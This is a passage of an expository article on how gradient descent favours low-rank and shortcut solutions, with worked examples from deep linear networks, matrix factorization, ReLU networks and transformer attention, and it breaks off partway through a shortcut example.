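# The bias of gradient descent toward low-rank and shortcut solutions in transformers

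## Weight matrices, rank and implicit bias

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using weights, numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a large network, many weight settings fit the same examples equally well but can give different outputs on new inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, ends at one of these settings. Which one it reaches matters for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a task may require a rule about particular tokens, such as "repeat the previous token". Training can first produce a network that instead responds to one strong signal common to the whole input, and sometimes training does not progress beyond this stage.

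Gradient descent strengthens some directions in a weight matrix sooner than others. When a layer acts through a product of matrices that start close to zero, the directions with the most support in the data grow first, and the others follow later, if at all. A signal that many tokens share adds up across all of them, so its direction tends to have the most support. A rule about particular tokens may need several directions, each with less support, and once learning the shared signal has removed most of the error, little is left to drive learning of the rule. This effect depends on the initial weights, the optimizer and the data, and most of the proofs concern networks far simpler than the ones in use. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as almost entirely limited to deep linear networks, whose layers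 only multiply by matrices.

### Gradient descent and the solutions it reaches

Training starts from a loss L, a number that measures how badly the outputs miss their targets. The gradient ∇L collects the slopes of the loss with respect to every weight. If θ stands for all the weights together, gradient descent repeats the step

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁),

where η is the step size. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). As Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes, the continuous version is often easier to analyze.

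Even in a model with two weights, gradient descent favors some solutions over others that fit equally well. Suppose the model's output is 2w₁ + w₂, the single training target is 5, and the loss is half the squared error. The settings (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) all have zero loss, as does every other point on the line through them. The gradient is always a multiple of the training input, (2, 1), so the weights can move only along that direction. With a small enough step size, they converge to the solution closest to where they started, which is (2, 1) from (0, 0) and (3, −1) from (1, −2).

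The same holds for linear regression with any number of weights. Vardi reports that gradient flow ends at the zero-loss solution nearest to its starting point. Balzano and colleagues show that this happens because, with n examples and more than n weights, every gradient is a linear combination of the n training inputs, so the weights can change only by such combinations. If the weights start at zero, they end at the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm.

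Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though no explicit penalty in the loss favors them. Much of the interest in implicit bias comes from the possibility that it helps explain why networks with more weights than examples still do well on new data. But a preference for simple solutions helps only when the intended rule is the simple one.

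### The matrices of a transformer

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original design, in which each vector has 512 entries and each attention layer has eight heads that work in parallel. Each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K reduce a token's vector x to a query W_Qx and a key W_Kx, each with 64 entries. To score a pair of tokens, the head multiplies one token's query by the other's key entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides the scores by 8, the square root of 64, and the softmax function turns the scores for each query into positive weights that sum to one. The value matrix W_V reduces each token's vector to 64 entries, the head averages the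 resulting vectors using these weights, and the output matrix W_O expands the average back to 512 entries.

The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. One matrix expands the token's vector to 2,048 entries, a nonlinear step sets the negative entries to zero, and a second matrix reduces the vector back to 512 entries.

The attention score between tokens i and j is xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_Kxⱼ. From this form, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues argue in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that W_Q and W_K affect where a head attends only through the product W_QᵀW_K, and that W_O and W_V affect what it moves only through W_OW_V. For example, doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K leaves every score the same. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) generalizes this to any invertible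 change of the 64 query coordinates, which leaves attention unchanged if the keys undergo the matching inverse change. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to the tokens' positions, is an exception. It places a rotation between W_Q and W_K that depends on the distance between the two tokens, while W_O and W_V still form a plain product (*Functional Equivalence in Attention*, 2026).

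Weights are factored when they affect the network's output only through their product. Factoring changes how training proceeds, even when it doesn't change what the network can compute. Suppose the product of two numbers a and b should equal 1, with loss ½(ab − 1)². The slope in a is (ab − 1)b and the slope in b is (ab − 1)a. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle point, where both slopes are zero even though raising a and b together would lower the loss. A single weight w with loss ½(w − 1)² has slope −1 at zero, so it doesn't get stuck there. Small initialization (random starting weights close to zero) puts factored weights near a saddle point, and the loss may then plateau, hardly falling for a long time before it drops.

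### Singular values and rank

To describe what grows during training one needs a way to take a matrix apart. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a unit-length input direction, and each u is a unit-length output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The singular values σ are never negative and by convention are listed from largest to smallest.

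Each term contains an outer product uvᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Applied to a vector x, it returns u multiplied by the number vᵀx, so the parts of x orthogonal to v have no effect. In the vocabulary of Elhage and colleagues, it reads one direction of the input, v, and writes one direction of the output, u. This makes it a rank-one channel, and the rank of a weight matrix is the number of such channels it needs, which equals the number of its nonzero singular values. In the original transformer, the 512-by-512 query-key product has rank at most 64 because W_Q and W_K pass through 64 coordinates. The architecture sets this limit, while implicit bias concerns how much of the available rank training uses.

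A 3-by-3 matrix can mix the numbers at three positions in a sequence. The averaging matrix A has one third in every entry, and the identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A maps both (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) to (1, 1, 1), while I returns each input unchanged. The averaging matrix has rank one because it computes only the average of the three numbers and copies it to every position, so its output doesn't show which position held the 3. The identity has rank three because it copies each number separately, which takes three channels. A matrix that copies each position's neighbor around a circle also has rank three.

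Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero. Mix nine tenths of A with one tenth of I and the rank is three, although the matrix does little except average. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure for such cases. Divide each singular value by their total to get shares pₖ, and take

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

The result is 1 when one channel carries everything and equals the rank when all the nonzero singular values are the same size.

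| Matrix | Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (averaging) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9A + 0.1I | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 | about 1.76 | 1.2 |
| I (identity) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last column gives the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Penalizing it favors low rank. Other measures of effective size can disagree. The stable rank, for instance, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, which is 1.02 for the mixed matrix. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, prefer effective rank for LLaMA-type language models because stable rank can stay near one while many weaker directions are still active. In a model they trained with a nuclear-norm penalty, they could reduce each matrix to its effective rank without harming quality, but reducing it further harmed quality sharply.

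Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its effective rank. This matters when training starts from small weights, because a random matrix with tiny entries has a high effective rank even though it has almost no effect. A fall in effective rank early in training may therefore mean only that one channel has grown larger than the noise.

Implicit bias can apply to whole weight matrices as well as single weights. Vardi describes a result for deep linear networks that sort inputs into two classes. If gradient flow drives the standard classification loss to zero, every matrix before the last layer approaches rank one. The result is modest, because a network with one output needs only one channel, but it shows that gradient flow discards harmless channels that the architecture left available. It is less clear what gradient flow minimizes in general. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse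 Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews theoretical results suggesting that norms, or any closed formula in the weights, may not be enough to explain the bias, though these results do not rule out a tendency toward low rank.

### Shared signals, local rules and shortcuts

A rule has local structure when each output depends on particular tokens or positions, such as the previous token, rather than on a summary of the whole input. The simplest case is copying the input at the same position. Suppose a network with three positions is trained to copy its input, and each input number is 10 plus an independent random deviation with mean 0 and variance 1. A network that outputs zero has an expected squared error of 101 at each position. The averaging matrix A reduces this error from 101 to 2/3, a drop of more than 99 percent, but the network gives the same output at all three positions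 and has learned nothing about copying. The remaining error lies entirely in the two directions that A discards.

An attention head does this averaging, called uniform attention, when all its scores are equal. A query-key product of zero makes them equal, so a head with small initial weights starts close to uniform attention. The head computes its table of attention weights from the input, so the table is not a weight matrix, and its rank can differ from that of the query-key product. A zero query-key product has rank zero, but the uniform attention table it produces has rank one. In language models, where each token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the uniform table for three tokens has rows (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and therefore rank three.

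Averaging in the copying task is a shortcut, meaning a feature or computation that lowers the training loss without being the rule the task was meant to teach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word more narrowly, for decision rules that pass tests drawn from the same source as the training data but fail when conditions change. They trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels. It learned location, and did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the objects. Unlike their definition, the wider one also covers a computation that a network relies on for part of training and later stops using.

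Location in the star pictures depends on particular positions, so a shortcut need not be an average or have low rank. A low-rank solution is also not always a shortcut, since the averaging matrix would have been the right answer if the task had been to report the mean of the three numbers.

### Trained weights, weight change and single updates

Claims that something in a network "is low-rank" can refer to at least three different objects: the trained weight matrix W, the change in that matrix over training ΔW, and the update at a single step. As Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *GaLore*, the trained matrix equals the initial matrix plus the sum of all the updates, so ΔW is that sum.

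A weight change, the trained matrix it produces and the individual updates that make it up can all have different ranks. If training starts from the 3 × 3 identity matrix I and adds the averaging matrix A, the change has rank one but the trained matrix has rank three. If training instead turns I into A, the trained matrix has rank one but the change, A − I, has rank two. Low-rank updates can also add up to a full-rank matrix. For example, three rank-one updates that each add a 1 at a different diagonal position of a zero matrix sum to the identity.

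The gradient of a weight matrix can also have low rank for a reason unrelated to any bias of gradient descent. The gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each token, of the vector entering the matrix and the error signal coming back. *Backward Lens* (2024) proves that its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens, so a gradient from one token has rank at most one, whatever the network has learned. This limit has no effect in a large batch, where there are more tokens than the matrix has dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues, for example, trained on about 25,000 source tokens at a time with a model width of 512. Low rank in such a gradient would need another explanation, and Zhao and colleagues offer one for plain gradient steps on gradients of a certain algebraic form. Their general result only limits the stable rank to half the width of the matrix, and they reach rank one under a much more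 restrictive condition. Even if the gradient has low rank, the update need not when an optimizer such as Adam rescales each entry separately.

Zhao and colleagues state that the weights themselves need not be low-rank. In linear regression with a high-rank solution, no low-rank matrix can be optimal, whatever the optimizer. Their training method instead restricts the updates to a low-rank subspace for a few hundred steps, then switches to another, which lets it build up full-rank weights.

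The evidence for low rank is stronger for the weight change ΔW. Balzano and colleagues plot its singular values for the next-to-last layer of four image classifiers, one of them a transformer, and in each only a small share of the values grow appreciably. They also say that the best weights of nonlinear networks are often not low-rank. Both can be true because the initial matrix is usually random and full-rank, and most of it survives training. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) likewise makes its central claim about the difference between trained and initial weights. The distinction between trained weights and weight change matters much less under small initialization, because the starting matrix is close to zero and the two are nearly equal.

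## Why gradient descent learns large singular directions first

A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ maps the input x to a layer of hidden units and W₂ maps the hidden units to the output. A single matrix could compute anything this network can, so any difference in how the two train on the same data comes from the factoring. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of such networks exactly for one family of starting points. Their solution shows why gradient descent learns strong directions first and how much later it learns weaker ones.

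### The equation for one direction

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, and let C be the average of yxᵀ over the data, where y is the target. C records how strongly each input predicts each output. For uncorrelated inputs the expected squared loss ½‖y − Wx‖² equals ½‖C − W‖² plus a constant, so training amounts to fitting the product W = W₂W₁ to C. By the chain rule, gradient flow moves the two layers as

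dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

Each layer's equation multiplies the remaining error C − W₂W₁ by the other layer's weights. If both layers' weights are close to zero, both change slowly however large the error is.

Now write C as its singular value decomposition, a sum of terms s·uvᵀ. Saxe and colleagues start the network so that W₁ reads each input direction v into a hidden direction of its own, and W₂ reads that hidden direction and writes the matching u. The hidden directions are perpendicular, so the channels never interfere, and the matrix equations split into one pair of ordinary equations per channel. If p is the channel's gain in the first layer and q its gain in the second, then

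dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq).

Multiplying the first equation by p and the second by q gives the same right-hand side, so p² − q² stays constant during training. Weights that start balanced, with p = q, therefore stay balanced. The strength of the whole channel is a = pq, and the product rule gives

da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

The factor s − a is the error left in this direction. The factor 2a comes from having two layers. While a is tiny the equation is close to da/dt = 2sa, which is exponential growth at rate 2s, and the growth slows only as a approaches s. From a starting strength a₀ the solution is

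a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

This S-shaped curve reaches half its final height at time t ≈ ln(s/a₀)/(2s). Saxe and colleagues give a time twice as long, ln(s/ε)/s, because they count from a strength of ε until the channel is within ε of s, which includes the slow final approach. The climb from 10 to 90 percent of the final height takes about 2.2/s whatever the value of a₀, so smaller initial weights delay the climb but don't slow it.

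A single matrix trained on the same data, by contrast, learns strong and weak directions at the same relative rate. It follows dW/dt = C − W, so a direction with singular value s grows as s(1 − e^(−t)), and every direction reaches half its final strength at t = 0.69.

### A worked example, and the plateau in it

Take a task with two directions, s = 4 and s = 1, both starting at a₀ = 0.001. The half-rise times are ln(3999)/8 ≈ 1.04 and ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. (Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.)

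| Time | Strength, s = 4 | Strength, s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

At t = 1.5 the product matrix is very nearly rank one, and the loss has already fallen by 94 percent. The loss then almost stops falling because the second channel is still too weak to reduce the remaining error quickly. With a₀ = 0.000001, the two half-rise times would be 1.90 and 6.91, and this brief plateau would instead last for most of the run.

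The loss plateaus when training passes near a saddle point. A channel stops changing when it has fitted its direction or when both its layers are zero, so the gradient is zero when the two strengths are (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) or (4, 1). Only (4, 1) is a minimum, and the other three are saddle points. The run starts near (0, 0), moves close to (4, 0), and stays there until the second channel has grown enough to move it toward (4, 1). The learned matrix is therefore close to a matrix of rank zero, then one, then two. Saxe and colleagues note that earlier work had shown that every local minimum of this kind of linear network is a global one, so training eventually gets past each plateau.

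Although perfectly separated channels are an artificial starting point, training from small random weights nearly produces them. While the weights are tiny, the term W₂W₁ in the error is negligible, so the equations are approximately linear. Along each singular direction, the sum of the two layers' contributions then grows like e^(st), while their difference shrinks like e^(−st). The layers become nearly balanced relative to their size, and the direction with the largest singular value outgrows the rest. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, compare this phase to power iteration, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix.

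Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 orthogonal input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random initial weights followed the predicted S-curves reasonably well, with some delay because the channels at first compete for hidden units.

### What more layers change

With N matrices in the product, the gradient for any one layer passes through all the others. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived the resulting equation for any smooth enough (analytic) loss, again under gradient flow from balanced layers. If σ is a singular value of the product W, with singular vectors u and v, then

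dσ/dt = −N σ^(2 − 2/N) ⟨∇ℓ(W), uvᵀ⟩.

The last term is the slope of the loss ℓ in the direction uvᵀ, which measures how quickly strengthening this channel would currently reduce the loss. Depth enters the equation only through the factor in front. This factor is 1 for one matrix, 2σ for two, and 3σ^(4/3) for three, and the exponent approaches 2 as the number of matrices N grows. For two matrices with squared loss and aligned directions, the right-hand side reduces to 2a(s − a).

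A larger exponent makes strong channels change faster relative to weak ones. Suppose one channel has strength 4, another has strength 0.01, and the loss has the same slope along each. With one matrix, both channels change at the same speed. With two matrices, the stronger channel changes 400 times as fast as the weaker one, and with three, about 2,900 times as fast.

The effect on rank depends on how much a weak direction has grown by the time a strong one reaches full size. Suppose the strengths in the data are s₁ > s₂. At depth two, both channels grow exponentially from an initial strength a₀, so when the first reaches full size, the second has reached roughly a₀^(1 − s₂/s₁). That is small in the worked example, where s₂/s₁ is a quarter. If the ratio is 0.9, the exponent is only 0.1, and keeping the second channel down to 0.01 would take an initial strength of about 10⁻²⁰. At depth three,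 the second channel reaches a₀/(1 − s₂/s₁)³, which is 1,000a₀ for a ratio of 0.9, so an initial strength of 10⁻⁵ is enough. Li and colleagues proved that the leftover is proportional to the initial scale at any depth of three or more, for a rank-one first phase starting from a small multiple of the identity matrix. Adding layers beyond three helps little.

This agrees with experiments by Arora and colleagues, who trained products of two, three and four matrices to fill in the missing entries of 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.001. Reducing them further changed the results at depth two but had no visible effect at depths three and four. The researchers suspected that depth two could match the greater depths, but only with initial weights far smaller than is customary in deep learning.

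### From the order of learning to the final solution

In the worked example, the network eventually learns both directions and reaches the same solution as a single matrix would. The bias determines the order in which it learns them. This order affects the final solution only when more than one matrix fits the data, because training stops as soon as it reaches a matrix that fits, and one that fits early is likely to have low rank.

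Theorists study this case through matrix completion, in which the learner sees some entries of an unknown matrix and has to predict the others. In matrix sensing, each observation is a weighted sum of the entries, with the weights collected in a measurement matrix. Matrix completion is the special case in which each observation reveals one entry. If gradient descent trains the matrix directly from zero, the missing entries stay at zero because the loss doesn't depend on them. Training the matrix as a product of factors changes them, because every factor entry contributes to many entries of the product.

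This line of work began with an experiment in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017). They took 300 random measurements of 50-by-50 matrices of rank two, far too few to determine a general matrix, and trained a factorization UUᵀ in which U was also 50 by 50, so that nothing limited the rank. With small initial weights and small steps, gradient descent recovered the hidden matrix well, and its solutions had nearly the smallest nuclear norm of any matrix that fitted the data. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, in general, factored gradient descent converges to the solution of minimum nuclear norm as the step size and initial weights go to zero. Unfactored gradient descent from zero instead finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries, as in linear regression.

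They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that they give the same product in either order. For example, with a single measurement matrix A, the solution at any time is exp(cA)X₀exp(cA), where X₀ is the starting matrix and c is a number that changes during training. If X₀ is nearly zero, c has to become very large before the product can fit the data. By then, as before, exponential growth has made the components along the leading eigenvectors of A much larger than the rest. The formula fails when the measurements don't commute, which is usually the case for single-entry measurements.

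The first doubts about the conjecture came from experiments. Arora and colleagues extended the commuting theorem to products of any depth. The extended theorem predicted the same solution at every depth, but results in their matrix completion experiments improved with depth. They then compared trained factorizations with the true minimum-nuclear-norm solutions. With many observed entries the two agreed, because the lowest-rank and lowest-nuclear-norm solutions coincide in that case. With few entries, the factorizations had a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solutions.

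### Greedy low-rank learning

Li and colleagues base their account on a procedure called greedy low-rank learning rather than on a norm. The procedure starts from the zero matrix and fits the data as well as it can with rank one. If the result is not a global minimum, it adds one small new column to the factor, pointing in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and trains again with rank two. It keeps raising the rank this way until it reaches a global minimum. They claim that gradient flow from vanishingly small weights follows the same path, with each stage ending near a saddle point that the next stage escapes.

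Li and colleagues fully prove the result for the first stage, provided that the leading eigenvalue of −∇f(0), the matrix that drives growth at the origin, is positive and strictly larger than the second, and that the initial weights overlap with the leading eigenvector. For later stages, the theorem assumes that the trajectory is already partly aligned with the right escape direction when it arrives near the next saddle. They expect this to hold except in special cases, but did not prove it. In their simulations on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank three with 30 percent of its entries observed, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely when the initial weights were smaller.

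The theorem for the first stage is enough to refute the conjecture. Suppose we know only three entries of a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix, along with their mirror images. The entry in row 1, column 3 is 1, and the entries in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3 are both 100. The smallest nuclear norm consistent with these entries is 400, and a rank-two matrix attains it. Gradient flow from tiny weights instead goes to the rank-one matrix vvᵀ with v = (1, 100, 1, 100), whose nuclear norm is 20,002. For the unknown entry in row 2, column 4, the minimum-norm solution predicts 1 and the rank-one solution predicts 10,000. Which prediction is better depends on whether the true matrix has low rank.

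The procedure is greedy, but it does not necessarily minimize rank. Each stage finds a solution that is only locally best for its rank, so the procedure can move on to a higher rank even when a lower one would have worked.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, also ruled out every other norm, using a 2-by-2 matrix with one missing entry. The off-diagonal entries are 1, the lower-right entry is 0, and the learner has to fill in the upper-left entry, w. Setting w = 0 makes both singular values 1, which gives the smallest possible nuclear norm and the highest possible effective rank, 2. Setting w = 10 gives singular values of about 10.1 and 0.1 and an effective rank of about 1.06. As |w| grows without limit, every norm of the matrix grows too, and the effective rank approaches 1.

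Gradient flow takes the second route whenever the product matrix starts with a positive determinant. For balanced layers at any depth of two or more, the determinant can't change sign during training, but every exact solution has determinant −1. As the off-diagonal entries approach 1, the determinant stays positive only if the product of w and the lower-right entry stays above roughly 1. The lower-right entry has to shrink toward zero to fit the data, so w must keep the same sign as that entry and grow in magnitude without limit. The usual symmetric random initializations give a positive determinant with probability one half. If the target for the lower-right entry is a small nonzero number instead of 0, the norms stay finite, though they can still end up far above their minimum.

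This problem is contrived because it needs exact zeros in particular positions, and gradient descent never reaches a rank-one matrix on it because every exact solution has rank two. It still shows that factored gradient descent does not, in general, minimize any single norm, because training on this problem can increase all norms at once. Razin and Cohen suggest that rank is a more useful description, and the greedy account explains why rank should stay low.

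### When the conditions fail

The effect disappears if the initial weights are too large. The waiting time ln(s/a₀)/(2s) is long only if a₀ is much smaller than s. With a₀ = 0.5 in the two-direction example, the weaker channel starts halfway to its target, so there is no rank-one stage. Large weights can remove the effect even if the product starts at zero. Suppose that in each direction the first layer has gain p = 10 and the second has gain q = 0. The growth equation is da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). A tiny change in q is enough to learn the channel, so p² + q² stays close to 100 throughout. Both directions then reach half strength at about t = 0.007, just as they would reach it together in a single matrix with a larger step size.

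This is a small example of the lazy, or kernel, regime. In this regime, a large network's weights stay so close to their initial values that its output is almost a linear function of the weight change, and the multiplicative growth disappears. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) point out in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that a network can escape this regime through small initialization, large step sizes, noisy updates or weight decay.

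Practical networks don't start from nearly zero, so it matters whether any of the result holds at ordinary scales. *InRank* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies the change in the weights instead of the weights themselves. For a two-layer linear network whose channels start out separated, it proves that each singular value of the change in the product follows the S-curve above minus its starting value a₀. The paper presents this as removing the need for infinitesimal weights. The formula does hold without them, but the directions appear one at a time only if s is much larger than a₀. More encouragingly, when a two-layer perceptron was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, its weight changes grew a few directions at a time under three standard initialization schemes.

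When two directions have the same singular value s, gradient descent learns them together, so the rank jumps by two with no rank-one stage. The data don't determine a single leading direction, because any rotation of the pair is an equally valid choice. Nearly equal singular values behave the same way unless the initial weights are extraordinarily small, as the figure of 10⁻²⁰ shows. This limits what the theory predicts about tasks such as copying, where the target is an identity matrix and all directions are equally strong.

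A single unfactored weight matrix with uncorrelated inputs does not learn strong directions first, since all directions reach half their final strength at the same time. But when inputs are correlated and vary much more along one direction than another, even a single matrix learns the high-variance direction first.

Correlated inputs also affect learning with factored weights. Suppose the inputs have variance λ along a singular direction v, and the directions of greatest input variance line up with the singular directions of C. The channel then obeys da/dt = 2a(s − λa) and ends at s/λ, while its early growth rate is still 2s. Of two channels with the same final weight, the one with more input variance therefore has the larger s and is learned sooner. If both final weights are 1 and the input variances are 100 and 1, the values of s are also 100 and 1, and the first channel rises in about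 a hundredth of the time.

If training stops early, the learned matrix can effectively lack the directions that gradient descent learns late. At a₀ = 0.001, a channel with s = 0.01 reaches half strength at about t = 110, which is about a hundred times as long as the channel with s = 4 takes. All of these calculations assume plain gradient descent, and an optimizer that rescales its updates can change how long each channel takes to learn.

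### Networks with nonlinear layers

Saxe and colleagues repeated their simulation with a tanh nonlinearity in the hidden layer and found similar curves, though they cautioned that the match probably depends on the problem. A tanh unit is nearly linear for small inputs, so a tanh network with small initial weights starts out approximately linear and can behave like a linear network early in training. This reasoning doesn't apply to ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, because they have a kink at zero that remains however small the weights are.

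Bantzis and colleagues avoid this problem by studying how a deep ReLU network leaves the saddle point at the origin. For very small weights, the loss is approximately a constant plus the sum of the network's outputs, each multiplied by the slope of the loss at zero output. Scaling all the weights of an L-layer network without biases by a factor of k multiplies this sum by k^L. At some weight settings, the downhill direction points exactly along the weights themselves, so training enlarges them without changing their proportions. Bantzis and colleagues call these settings escape directions. Each has a speed, and the fastest, called the optimal escape direction, plays the role that the top singular direction plays in a linear network.

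They report that in the optimal escape direction, the leading singular value of layer ℓ, counting from the input, is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. That is a factor of 2 at layer 16 and 3 at layer 81. The precise theorem bounds the share of the squared singular values outside the leading one by 8z/(1 − z), where z = c/√ℓ and c is a constant that depends on the data and the escape speed. A share cannot exceed one, so the bound is informative only when z is below 1/9, which means layers beyond 81c². If c were 1, the bound would first constrain the weights at layer 82.

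The proof relies on the fact that a fast escape requires using the weights efficiently. The total size of the weights is fixed and the output depends on a product over many layers, so any layer that spreads its weight over several directions passes on less of the signal. Only a limited number of layers can do this if the escape is to be fast. Once the activations are close to rank one at some layer, the optimal direction keeps them that way in every later layer. The nonlinearity also has less effect in deeper layers, because the values reaching the later ReLUs become almost entirely non-negative and pass through unchanged.

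The pattern seems to appear much earlier than the theorem guarantees. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network from small weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After the first drop in the loss, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six. A second one emerged toward the end of training. Balzano and colleagues likewise say that deeper layers tend to show more low-rank structure than shallow ones.

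A linear network leaves the origin with rank one in every layer, but a ReLU network may need several directions in its early layers to compute a useful nonlinear feature before passing it along a single channel. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with eight points evenly spaced around a circle, where the loss pulls the output up at one point and down at the next. In a three-layer network, the best escape direction with rank one in every layer has speed 0.414, while a direction whose first matrix has rank two reaches 0.5. When they ran gradient descent on this problem with the total size of the weights held fixed, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction.

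The theorem describes the optimal escape direction but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. Finding it is NP-hard even for shallow networks, so the necessary width could be exponential in the worst case. The proof also doesn't follow the network to its second saddle. In linear networks, balanced, rank-one layers stay that way under gradient flow, which lets the argument continue from one plateau to the next. ReLU networks preserve only a weaker form of balance. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later escapes raise the rank step by step, as in the linear case, with rank redefined as the width of the narrowest intermediate representation through which the network's function can pass. Their analysis doesn't cover attention layers, which need a separate theory.

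## How a shared signal is learned before, or instead of, a local rule

Under the growth equation of Saxe and colleagues, a network can miss a local rule in two ways. A signal that many inputs share can delay the rule, in which case the network learns it with longer training. Or a shortcut can predict the label instead, and the network then hardly learns the rule at all. Two small calculations illustrate these cases in two-layer linear networks trained by gradient flow from balanced layers, a setting that leaves out most of what happens in a transformer. In the first, the channels grow independently. In the second, two paths reduce the same error, so growth in one leaves less error for the other to reduce.

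### A shared signal that delays copying

Suppose a network has to copy each of n inputs to the output at the same position, so the target is the identity matrix. Each input has mean zero and variance one, and every pair of inputs has correlation r, so the covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and r everywhere else. One eigenvector weights every input equally, so it corresponds to their average, and its eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r. The other n − 1 eigenvectors describe differences between inputs, and each has eigenvalue 1 − r.

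The eigenvalue λ of a direction is the variance of the inputs along it. Because the targets are copies of the inputs, it is also the strength of the training signal in that direction, and each channel follows

da/dt = 2λa(1 − a).

Every channel ends at strength 1, but the time a channel takes to reach half strength, ln(1/a₀ − 1)/(2λ), is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue λ. With n = 100 and r = 0.1, λ is 10.9 for the average and 0.9 for every other channel. From a starting strength of a₀ = 0.001, the average reaches half strength at t = 0.32 and the other channels at t = 3.84, which is about 12 times as long.

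| Time | Strength, average | Strength, each other direction | Squared error, % of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 99.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.002 | 92.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 88.0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 82.9 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 59.7 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.1 |

The network learns the average first, even though it explains only 10.9 percent of the variance, because all of that variance lies in one direction. The remaining 89.1 percent is spread over 99 directions with 0.9 percent each. Those directions have equal eigenvalues, so the network learns them together. The loss would drop slightly at first, plateau while the network gives nearly the same output at every position, and then drop suddenly. The 99 weak channels grow exponentially the whole time, so the sudden drop does not reflect a sudden change inside the network.

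The ratio grows with the number of inputs. At the same correlation, 1,000 inputs would give a ratio of 112 instead of 12. With 100 inputs and a correlation of 0.01, the ratio is only 2, and with no correlation the average has no advantage.

A single unfactored matrix would also learn the average 12 times sooner than every other direction, because the ratio comes from the data, but it would show no plateau. By the time the average is 99 percent learned, the unfactored matrix has learned 32 percent of every other direction, while the two-layer network has learned 0.3 percent.

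### A shortcut that displaces the intended rule

Suppose a label y is either 1 or −1, and a network receives two inputs that each determine it. The shortcut input is py and the intended input is qy, with signal strengths p = 2 and q = 1. If a and b are the strengths of the shortcut and intended paths, the prediction is (pa + qb)y, and the loss is ½(1 − pa − qb)². Either path alone can bring the loss to zero, with a = ½ and b = 0, or a = 0 and b = 1.

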